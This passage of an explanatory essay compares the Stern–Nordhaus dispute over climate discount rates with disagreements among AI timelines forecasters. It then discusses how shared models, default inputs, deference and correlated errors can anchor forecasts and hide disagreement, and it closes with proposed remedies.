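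In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) used a loss of this second kind to show how the choice of inputs could reverse a decision. Suppose people can give up 1% of GDP now to avoid losing 5% of GDP in a century. With Stern's inputs, each dollar spent brings benefits worth $4.50 today. Weitzman thought most economists would find 2% for time preference, 2 for the elasticity and 2% for growth reasonable. With those inputs, each dollar spent brings benefits worth about 9 cents today.

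### Nordhaus runs his model with Stern's inputs

Stern used a different integrated assessment model, PAGE, so his conclusions might have come from its equations or his view of the damage rather than from his discounting. Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, tested the discounting separately with an input swap. He ran DICE with his own values, then with Stern's time preference and elasticity. In a third run, he kept Stern's time preference but raised the elasticity until the model's return on investment matched observed market returns.

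| Run | Pure time preference | Elasticity | Carbon price in 2015, per tonne of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's values | 1.5% | 2 | $35 |
| Stern's discounting | 0.1% | 1 | $360 |
| Stern's time preference, matched to market returns | 0.1% | about 3 | $36 |

(A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the first two prices are about $10 and $98 per tonne of carbon dioxide.)

The second run shows that someone who accepted every equation in DICE could still arrive at a policy as urgent as Stern's. More surprisingly, the third shows that someone who agreed with Stern about treating all generations almost equally could still arrive at Nordhaus's carbon price, by assuming that extra money means very little to people as rich as our descendants. Nordhaus concluded that Stern's case depended on both near-zero time preference and a particular elasticity.

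But an elasticity of 3 also applies outside climate policy, where it implies that a dollar is worth 1,000 times as much to someone ten times poorer. Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, point out that, except when discounting the future, most cost-benefit studies treat a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, which means an elasticity of zero. They found it ironic that critics accused Stern of choosing too low a value. Anyone who gives less weight to future losses because the victims will be rich should also give more weight to losses among the poor, such as people on the coast of Bangladesh, but most models did only the first.

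The swap left out some of Stern's assumptions. Tol and Yohe (2006) agreed that his low discount rate raised his estimate of the damage, but they also criticized him for counting risk twice and for assuming that societies' vulnerability would stay the same for two centuries or more. They considered the discount rate debatable but called the other two choices substandard analysis. Correcting those two errors would have lowered Stern's figures without narrowing the disagreement over the discount rate.

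### Why identifying the inputs did not end the dispute

Economists already knew that the discount rate was the crux. Weitzman recounts that Nordhaus had the same argument with the economist William Cline more than a decade earlier, over slightly different numbers. Cline assumed a time preference of zero, an elasticity of 1.5 and growth of 1%, which gave a discount rate of 1.5%, and like Stern he recommended strong action.

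The two sides also disagreed about what would count as evidence. Nordhaus wanted the inputs to match how people save and invest. Weitzman supported this view by arguing that, with Stern's time preference and elasticity, a family facing a steady 6% return ought to save about 98% of its income, which nobody does. Sterner and Persson replied that a government choosing climate policy has to make an ethical judgement, which it can't derive from what people do in markets.

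Market evidence would be hard to use even if everyone accepted it. Weitzman put the return on safe government bills at about 1% a year and on shares at about 7%. To explain both with the standard theory, he needed the implausible values of 151% a year for time preference and 150 for elasticity.

Which of the two returns to use depends on whether climate damage rises and falls with the rest of the economy, which is an empirical question. If it does, as most of the models assume, the return on shares is the right one. If the damage is mostly to farming, coasts and wild landscapes, which depend little on growth elsewhere, a rate closer to the safe return is better. Weitzman showed that an even mixture of the two gives 1.7% over a century, close to Stern's figure.

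The mixture is so low because the calculation averages the value of a future dollar at each rate, not the rates. The same applies to someone who thinks Stern and Nordhaus are equally likely to be right. The $1 trillion loss is worth $249 billion at Stern's rate and $4.7 billion at Nordhaus's, so its average value is $127 billion. A single discount rate of 2.1% gives the same result, whereas the midpoint of the two rates, 3.45%, gives about $34 billion.

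Experts have since come closer to agreeing on the overall rate than on the reasons for it. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 200 of them. Their recommendations ranged from 0% to 10%, with a mean of 2.27%, but more than three-quarters found the median of 2% acceptable. Most did not derive their recommendation from the simple Ramsey rule.

Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, later put similar questions to 29 philosophers who had worked on discounting and also found strong support for 2%. When they entered the philosophers' views into a recent version of DICE, the model produced policies in line with the United Nations' climate targets. But the philosophers disagreed about how ethics should enter the calculation. One thought it acceptable, and sometimes obligatory,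 to care more about people close to us than about those further away.

Experts who agree on a 2% discount rate could disagree if growth changed. Suppose two experts both assume 2% growth, but one uses no time preference and an elasticity of 1, while the other uses a time preference of 1% and an elasticity of 0.5. If growth then falls to 1%, the first expert's rate becomes 1% and the second's 1.5%. Both had valued the $1 trillion loss at $138 billion, but the first would now value it at $370 billion and the second at $226 billion.

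### A different equation with the same effect

Stern and Nordhaus both used models in which more goods can fully make up for damage to nature. Sterner and Persson changed this assumption, noting that as people get richer, they can have many more phones but no more wild rivers, so rivers become more valuable relative to phones. The effect could be extreme for food. If agriculture is 24% of the world economy, losing 1% of it might cost 0.24% of GDP, but losing half would cost far more than 12%, because people would pay almost anything for what was left.

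They gave people in DICE two things to enjoy, ordinary consumption C and the natural environment E:

welfare depends on (1 − γ) × C^(1 − 1/σ) + γ × E^(1 − 1/σ)

Here γ determines how much nature contributes to welfare, which they set at 10%, and σ measures how easily goods can replace nature. The value of nature relative to goods rises in proportion to (C/E)^(1/σ), and they chose σ = 0.5, which makes the exponent 2.

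Suppose the $1 trillion loss in the example is a piece of the natural world, valued at today's prices. With 2% growth, people consume about seven times as much in 100 years. If the amount of nature stays the same, its relative value rises about 52-fold. Discounting at Nordhaus's 5.5% then divides this higher value by 211, which leaves about $250 billion, the same as Stern's figure for an ordinary loss.

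Sterner and Persson found a similar match in the full model. They used an older and higher version of Nordhaus's time preference, which started at 3% and fell slowly:

| Version of DICE | Carbon dioxide in 2100, parts per million | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's time preference | over 600 | eventually more than 3.5°C |
| Stern's time preference | just under 450 | about 2°C |
| Nordhaus's time preference, with nature becoming more valuable | about 450 | slightly over 2°C, then falling |

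The result depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured well for nature as a whole. Raising σ to 1 almost eliminated the effect, because the value of nature then rises only as fast as consumption, and DICE already accounts for that by treating damage as a share of GDP.

Nordhaus had shown that the discount rate was decisive within the equations he and his critics were using. With an equation that made nature harder to replace, someone who kept Nordhaus's time preference would recommend something close to Stern's policy. Two economists who agreed on discounting could therefore disagree about policy as much as Nordhaus and Stern did, because one of them thought nature was harder to replace.

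### Catastrophes that a discount rate cannot shrink

Weitzman thought Stern might be right for the wrong reasons. He suspected that Stern's urgency came from a fear of catastrophe, which the model did not represent, and that this fear had influenced his unusually low values for time preference and the elasticity. The neuroscientist does something similar on purpose when she enters a training requirement she doesn't believe so that Cotra's model gives her date. In both cases, arguing about the number would not address the real reason for it.

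Weitzman wanted to include catastrophe directly in the calculation. In 2007 he put the chance of more than 6°C of warming within a century at about 3%. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he estimated that warming in about two centuries had a 5% chance of exceeding 10°C and a 1% chance of exceeding 20°C, though he called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

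His main argument was mathematical. People have never seen such warming, so they have to estimate both how likely it is and how wrong that estimate might be. The second uncertainty gives the distribution a *fat tail*, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse, while the harm can grow much faster. With an elasticity of 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much if a disaster has cut consumption to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much if it has cut it to a hundredth. If the second disaster is an eighth as likely as the first, it contributes 12.5 times as much to the dollar's expected value. A fall to a ten-thousandth, an eighth as likely again, contributes 1,250 times as much as the second disaster.

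Under Weitzman's assumptions, the total expected loss is infinite, and discounting can't make it finite. He called this result the dismal theorem. A modeller can get a finite answer by ignoring disasters beyond a certain size or capping how bad they can be, but the answer then depends on a cut-off that nobody knows how to choose. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus agreed that the choice of distribution was important, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet.

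### Pindyck's objection and Moore's synthesis

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that the models were worth arguing over. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he wrote that we learn "very little" from them. He objected that economists choose the discount rate arbitrarily, that the equations for damage have no basis in theory or data, and that we can learn nothing about catastrophes from the models. He thought governments would see the precise results and wrongly believe that somebody knows the answer.

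Some modellers proposed to deal with this by assigning probability distributions to the relationships they were unsure of. Pindyck argued in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* that drawing an equation's parameters at random gains little if the modeller doesn't know the equation's form. Weitzman shared many of these doubts but thought policy advice was impossible to evaluate without some model with explicit assumptions. Lifland defended the *AI 2027* forecasts in much the same way.

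By 2020 economists had changed the models in so many ways that it was possible to compare the effects. Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies. The *social cost of carbon* is the total harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, converted to today's value. They analysed how much of the variation in its logarithm each choice explained, after allowing for differences between the studies' average estimates:

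| Choice | Share of the explained variation |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 25% |
| Which model, and how it treats doubt about models | 24% |
| Whether warming slows economic growth permanently | 13% |
| How the model represents the climate | 7% |
| Parameters of the damage equation | 6% |
| How easily goods can replace nature | 5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility | 4% |
| Everything else | about 15% |

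Discounting is still the largest single source of disagreement, but together with the elasticity and the damage parameters it explains only 35% of the disagreement. Most of the rest comes from model structure. Moore and colleagues also estimated that adding nine structural features to a standard version of DICE, with everything else the same, raises the median from $124 to $245 per tonne. In a simpler comparison, studies with discount rates below 2.5% had a median about twice that of the others.

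These shares reflect what researchers chose to vary, so a feature they rarely included can look unimportant. Climate tipping points, changes that feed on themselves once they start, had a share of 0%, but only about 2% of the estimates included them.

The researchers who built the models also put more emphasis on structure. Moore and colleagues asked the studies' authors for their own best estimates. The 48 who answered in full gave an average of $142, while they believed the typical published estimate was $60. They attributed about two-thirds of the difference to structural choices, though many had proposed such changes themselves and may have given them too much weight. When Moore and colleagues reweighted the published estimates to match experts' views on both structure and discounting, the mean was $283.

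### Where the parallel with AI timelines holds

Input swaps were useful in both fields because small differences in a growth rate or a discount rate compound into large differences in the result, which few people can calculate in their heads. By swapping inputs, Nordhaus traced a tenfold difference in carbon prices to two numbers, and Lifland traced most of a 17-month gap to one. Nobody was persuaded by either swap to adopt the other side's number.

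In both cases, the answers also depended on the equations. Lifland and Kokotajlo's disagreement about the required time horizon changes the forecast date much less if each doubling is quicker than the last. Similarly, disagreement about time preference matters less for climate policy if nature is hard to replace, because even Nordhaus's value then leads to deep emissions cuts. People outside the original climate dispute found this out through years of work, which was possible because Nordhaus had made DICE available for others to modify.

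The parallel is weaker when it comes to settling the argument. Although the definition of the Automated Coder leaves room for dispute, a forecast that it will arrive in 2028 can turn out to be badly wrong, whereas nobody will ever observe that the correct rate of pure time preference was 0.1%. In the worked example, economic growth is the only input that will eventually be observed, and it accounts for between a tenth and a quarter of the gap between Stern and Nordhaus.

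Experts can reasonably settle on a discount rate that most of them find acceptable, because governments need one and a compromise respects several moral views. Governments can also publish results for more than one rate. Germany's environment agency, for example, puts the social cost of carbon at $223 with a time preference of 1% and $777 with a time preference of zero, so readers can see the choice. By contrast, agreement among forecasters on a date for advanced AI makes that date more likely to be right only to the extent that each of them has independent evidence.

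GATE contains the same two parameters as the Ramsey rule. Economists use them in DICE to recommend what people should do, but someone who uses GATE to forecast AI needs them to describe how investors will behave. Market returns are the relevant evidence for that forecast, whatever the user's ethics. Stern could therefore enter a time preference of 0.1% in a climate model and 1.5% in GATE without contradicting himself.

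## How a common model can anchor its users and hide disagreement

Swapping inputs can reveal a disagreement only if people formed their inputs independently. A shared model can bring people's forecasts closer together without giving them new evidence.

*Anchoring*, which is unrelated to the biological anchors in Cotra's model, happens when someone starts from a number the model displays and adjusts it too little. *Deference* happens when someone adopts a number because they trust the person who chose it. This may be reasonable, but their forecast then adds nothing to that person's. People can also agree because the model's equations turn different inputs into similar forecasts. Lifland and Jurkovic both got 2027 from the time horizon method although their required horizons differed by a factor of 80. An experimenter could test for anchoring by changing the default, for deference by hiding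 the author's name, and for agreement due to the equations by running both people's inputs through a different model.

Psychologists use the term "false consensus" for people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their views, which is different from this last result. Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House described the effect in 1977, after asking students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Students who agreed guessed that 62% of others would agree too, while those who refused guessed that 33% would.

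### Anchoring in experiments

In the best-known anchoring experiment, reported in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it stopped at. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

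A common measure of anchoring is

anchoring index = difference between the groups' typical answers ÷ difference between the anchors

For the wheel, this is 20 ÷ 55, or 36%. Experts also anchor. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and students inspect and value a house, and gave them different asking prices. The index was 41% for the agents and 48% for the students, though the agents denied that the asking price had influenced them. Anchoring has also replicated well. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found larger effects than the original study had.

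None of these experiments involved AI forecasting, and there seems to be no published test of whether a timelines website's defaults change what its users enter. The effect could be weaker for users who already have firm views. Some movement towards the default is also reasonable, because a forecaster's estimate contains information, unlike the spin of a wheel. But users may also keep defaults because many of the parameters are unfamiliar and keeping a default takes no effort. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) found that after one American company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, many kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen.

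### Whose numbers the website shows

The default date on the AI Futures Model's website was based on Lifland's values, but newspapers took it for Kokotajlo's despite a note at the top left of the site. The AI Futures Project wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) that it had switched the defaults to Kokotajlo's values to reduce confusion.

The change makes journalists less likely to credit the date to the wrong person, but it doesn't prevent anchoring, because users still start from one forecaster's numbers. At the time, Lifland thought the Automated Coder needed a time horizon of 125 years and Kokotajlo thought three, a difference of 5.4 doublings. If users' answers followed the default as closely as the estate agents' valuations followed the asking price, a typical user's answer would have fallen by about 2.2 doublings. At 5.5 months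 per doubling, that would bring the Automated Coder forward by a year. The real effect could be much smaller. The AI Futures Project could measure it by showing different defaults to randomly chosen visitors.

Sharing a model has not made the forecasts of its two main users, Kokotajlo and Lifland, converge. When a reader pointed this out in the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland found it somewhat concerning and Kokotajlo said it was causing him "angst". Another reader preferred a group of forecasters with varied views and no pressure to conform. Among people who have thought about the inputs for years, a shared model's influence is evidently weak enough to leave a two-year gap.

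### Deference among AI forecasters

In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk, named the people they deferred to most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any of the rest. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano came next. The survey's organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because they thought the three held views that relied on similar assumptions or arguments. Someone who averaged those three people's dates could therefore be counting much of the same reasoning three times.

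The survey was open to anyone, so its sample was probably not representative, and it didn't ask how much weight people gave to each name. The number who answered "myself" may also be too high. One forum user thought they had probably been too quick to give that answer, and that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had shaped even the views they considered their own.

The essay that advertised the survey, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, warned that people may treat one another's dates as independent when all of them come from the same ten or so people, and so feel more certain than the evidence justifies. A commenter added that technical arguments can disguise deference. Someone who hears an expert give a date and three reasons for it may think the reasons persuaded them, when they mostly trusted the expert. A shared model makes this mistake easy, because a user who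 has changed two of its 33 parameters may feel that the resulting date is their own.

Professional forecasters are also influenced by the people around them. According to the AI Futures Project's record, Lifland's timelines in 2021 were roughly the same as Karnofsky's. In mid-2024, his median for human-level AI moved from 2038 to 2035, at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected it sooner.

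### Kokotajlo follows the model

In December 2025 Kokotajlo noticed that the AI Futures Model clashed with his intuition. He felt that events would roughly follow *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two late, and that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model. With his inputs, the model gave 2029, and he added a year, partly out of caution.

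Later evidence favoured his intuition. His median moved earlier in both April and August 2026, and by November he expected even the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If that forecast is right, his intuitive estimate for the Automated Coder was also too late.

This is weak evidence that he should have ignored the model. Its date of 2029 was compatible with the events of a scenario set in 2027 happening two years late, and he added the extra year himself. Much of the April revision also came from entering newer data into the same model.

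Such verdicts can change quickly. In August 2026 Lifland still thought his own date of 2030 for the superhuman coder was better than the 2025 model's December 2028. Three months later he expected an AI able to replace every human AI researcher to arrive in 2027, which makes the model's date look more accurate than his.

### When seeing other people's estimates helps

Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) paid 144 students in Zurich for accurate estimates of facts such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border. Each student answered every question five times. Between attempts, students saw nothing, the average estimate of their 12-person group, or everyone's estimates, depending on the question. When they saw other people's answers, their own converged, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate. As the range of estimates narrowed, the truth was more often near its edge or outside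 it, but the students became more confident.

Later experiments found that seeing other people's estimates can help. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) put 1,360 people into groups, most of which let members see some of the others' estimates. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group average became more accurate, because people who were further from the truth tended to revise their answers more. When one person was at the centre of the network, the average moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not that made it more accurate. A website that shows every visitor the same forecaster's values resembles this second kind of network.

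Discussion can also be useful if groups stay separate. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires some general knowledge questions, then had them discuss some of the questions in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all the original answers. These questions had known answers, though, and discussion may correct fewer mistakes about a technology that nobody has built.

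### Shared data and shared error

People who never see each other's forecasts can still make the same mistake. Cotra and Davidson both used a training requirement derived from biological anchors. If that requirement is a thousand times too high, and Davidson's FLOP gap is correspondingly too wide, both their forecasts were at least six years too late for the same reason. GATE's default requirement comes from the same method, so its output is not an independent check on the requirement.

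METR's time horizons play a similar role in newer forecasts. The AI Futures Project's April update shortened both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's doubling times after METR revised its test and measured new models. Kokotajlo had worried in December about flaws in the measurements. The people METR timed on longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those it timed on shorter ones, and the way METR fits its curve can shorten an AI's measured horizon when the AI improves at some tasks. He guessed that these flaws made little difference, but if he was wrong, they affected both men's dates.

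Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler (1985) worked out how much information is lost when forecasts share errors. For *n* equally accurate forecasts whose errors have a correlation of *r* with one another,

equivalent number of independent forecasts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Correlation between errors | 3 forecasts | 10 forecasts | Any number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
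| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | at most 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | at most 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.2 | at most 1.25 |

If the errors in a hundred forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, the forecasts are worth less than two independent ones. Nobody knows the correlation for AI timelines, because the milestones haven't happened yet. Climate scientists can measure their models' errors against weather records. Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler did this in 2011 for 24 models and estimated that the set was worth only about eight independent models.

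The same problem arises when many people revise their forecasts in response to a single report, because a reader who treats each revision as new evidence counts the report repeatedly. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people moving their timelines earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz thought the direction was right but that some went too far, and he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought that much of the news should not have surprised anyone who had listened to the AI companies.

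### Did three methods really agree?

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's three methods for estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive gave nearly the same date, and he wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had done so "independently".

The claim is partly right. An error in METR's tests doesn't change what customers pay an AI company. But all three dates come from the same simulation, so an error in its projections of computing power and staff moves them all in the same direction. Halstead called those projections somewhat rough, and nobody had updated them since December.

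Comparing the forecasters is a better test. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland used the same three methods, and their medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. The date seems to have depended much more on who chose the inputs than on the method. This would make sense if Kokotajlo's general expectation of fast progress had influenced all his guesses, a possibility the group acknowledged. But some of the 26-month range came from adjustments outside the model, such as Lifland's allowance for undiscovered mistakes.

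Kokotajlo also compared the three dates with a fourth, based on how fast events were unfolding relative to *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. But he had helped write the scenario, which puts a similar milestone in 2027, so any pace in that range gives a date close to his others.

The more often the methods would agree even if the model were wrong, the less their agreement should have reassured him. Suppose he is 50% sure that the model is roughly right, and that the methods would agree 80% of the time if it is. If they would agree only 10% of the time when the model is wrong, their agreement should raise his confidence to 89%. If they would agree 70% of the time even when the model is wrong, because they share a simulation and reflect his own outlook, his confidence should rise only to 53%. The second case seems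 closer to the truth. By November, METR's findings were unexpected even under his version of the model.

### The range that stayed the same

Climate science has a famous example of an estimate that outlasted the reasoning behind it. Climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979, a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney had results from two groups of modellers, one near 2°C and the other near 4°C. The committee allowed half a degree for error on either side, which gave a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. International assessments kept that range through the 1990s, although the science changed enormously.

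In a 1998 article, van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and Shackley called the range an "anchoring device". They found that scientists had kept the same numbers by reinterpreting them. The range could mean the spread of model results or experts' judgement about the true value, and it had no fixed probability. Lahn, in *Boundary Objects*, presents their study as an example of an especially stable *boundary object*, a concept that several groups use together but understand differently. Van der Sluijs and colleagues saw the concept's imprecision as part of its value, because it let scientists and policy specialists with different concerns work together.

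The old range also turned out to be reasonable. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, put it back in 2013, and narrowed the range to 2.5°C to 4°C in 2021. The narrowing followed work by Steven Sherwood and colleagues (2020), who combined evidence from physical processes, recorded warming and ancient climates, and examined how much these depended on one another. But for decades, no one could have told from the numbers alone how much the evidence had changed, or that experts disagreed about what the range meant.

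A parameter in an AI timelines model can hide disagreement in the same way. Kokotajlo and Lifland count the hours in a time horizon differently when many people work on a task in parallel. If both entered a required horizon of ten years, swapping their inputs would reveal no difference between them, even though they meant different amounts of work.

### Remedies

A user can write down a date and a few important inputs before opening the model. In Lorenz's experiment, the students' first estimates varied more than their later ones and were about as accurate on average. Recording a first estimate shows how far someone later drifts towards the default and preserves a more independent number for anyone averaging several forecasts, though it doesn't prevent the drift.

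Someone who has already seen the default can try to think of reasons why it is wrong. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) asked 60 German car experts to value a used car after suggesting a price of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. The two groups' valuations differed by about 1,000 marks. Among experts who first had to argue against the suggested price, the difference was only about 350.

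Websites could also leave inputs blank. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues (2009) studied a company that required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its pension plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to opt in. This shows that people will choose if they have to, though they may not choose well. A user with no opinion about research taste might enter anything, so a sensible compromise would be to leave only the most important inputs blank. Cotra's list of six anchors could affect users' weights even if every cell were empty. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found that people who divide probability among a list of options lean towards equal shares.

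Blank inputs can't correct a mistake in the equations, but a rival model might expose one. Kwa's model, for example, gives a date in the early 2030s without using time horizons. The experiment in Buenos Aires suggests that rival teams should finish their forecasts before comparing them, though it didn't test models. In climate research, van der Sluijs (2010) makes a similar case for keeping disagreement visible, arguing that the search for consensus had given too little exposure to scientific and political dissent and had held back debate in the Netherlands. The paper proposes more openness about diverse views and deep uncertainty, but its evidence covers the failings of consensus and doesn't show how well openness works.

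Forecasters can also publish the difference between the model's output and their own forecast, with their reasons, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead do. Robert Fildes and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 computer-generated business forecasts that staff could adjust. In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments helped more than small ones, which often made the forecast worse. Businesses find out quickly whether an adjustment was right. AI forecasters may wait years, but they could get earlier feedback by publishing adjusted and unadjusted forecasts of next quarter's revenue or time horizons.

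People who aren't professional forecasters can say where their date came from. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* gives the example of someone who put their own numbers into the biological anchors model after thinking for half an hour, got 2030, and doesn't know whether they accept all the model's assumptions. Such statements give listeners the information they need to avoid counting the same opinion twice, but nobody seems to have tested whether this works.
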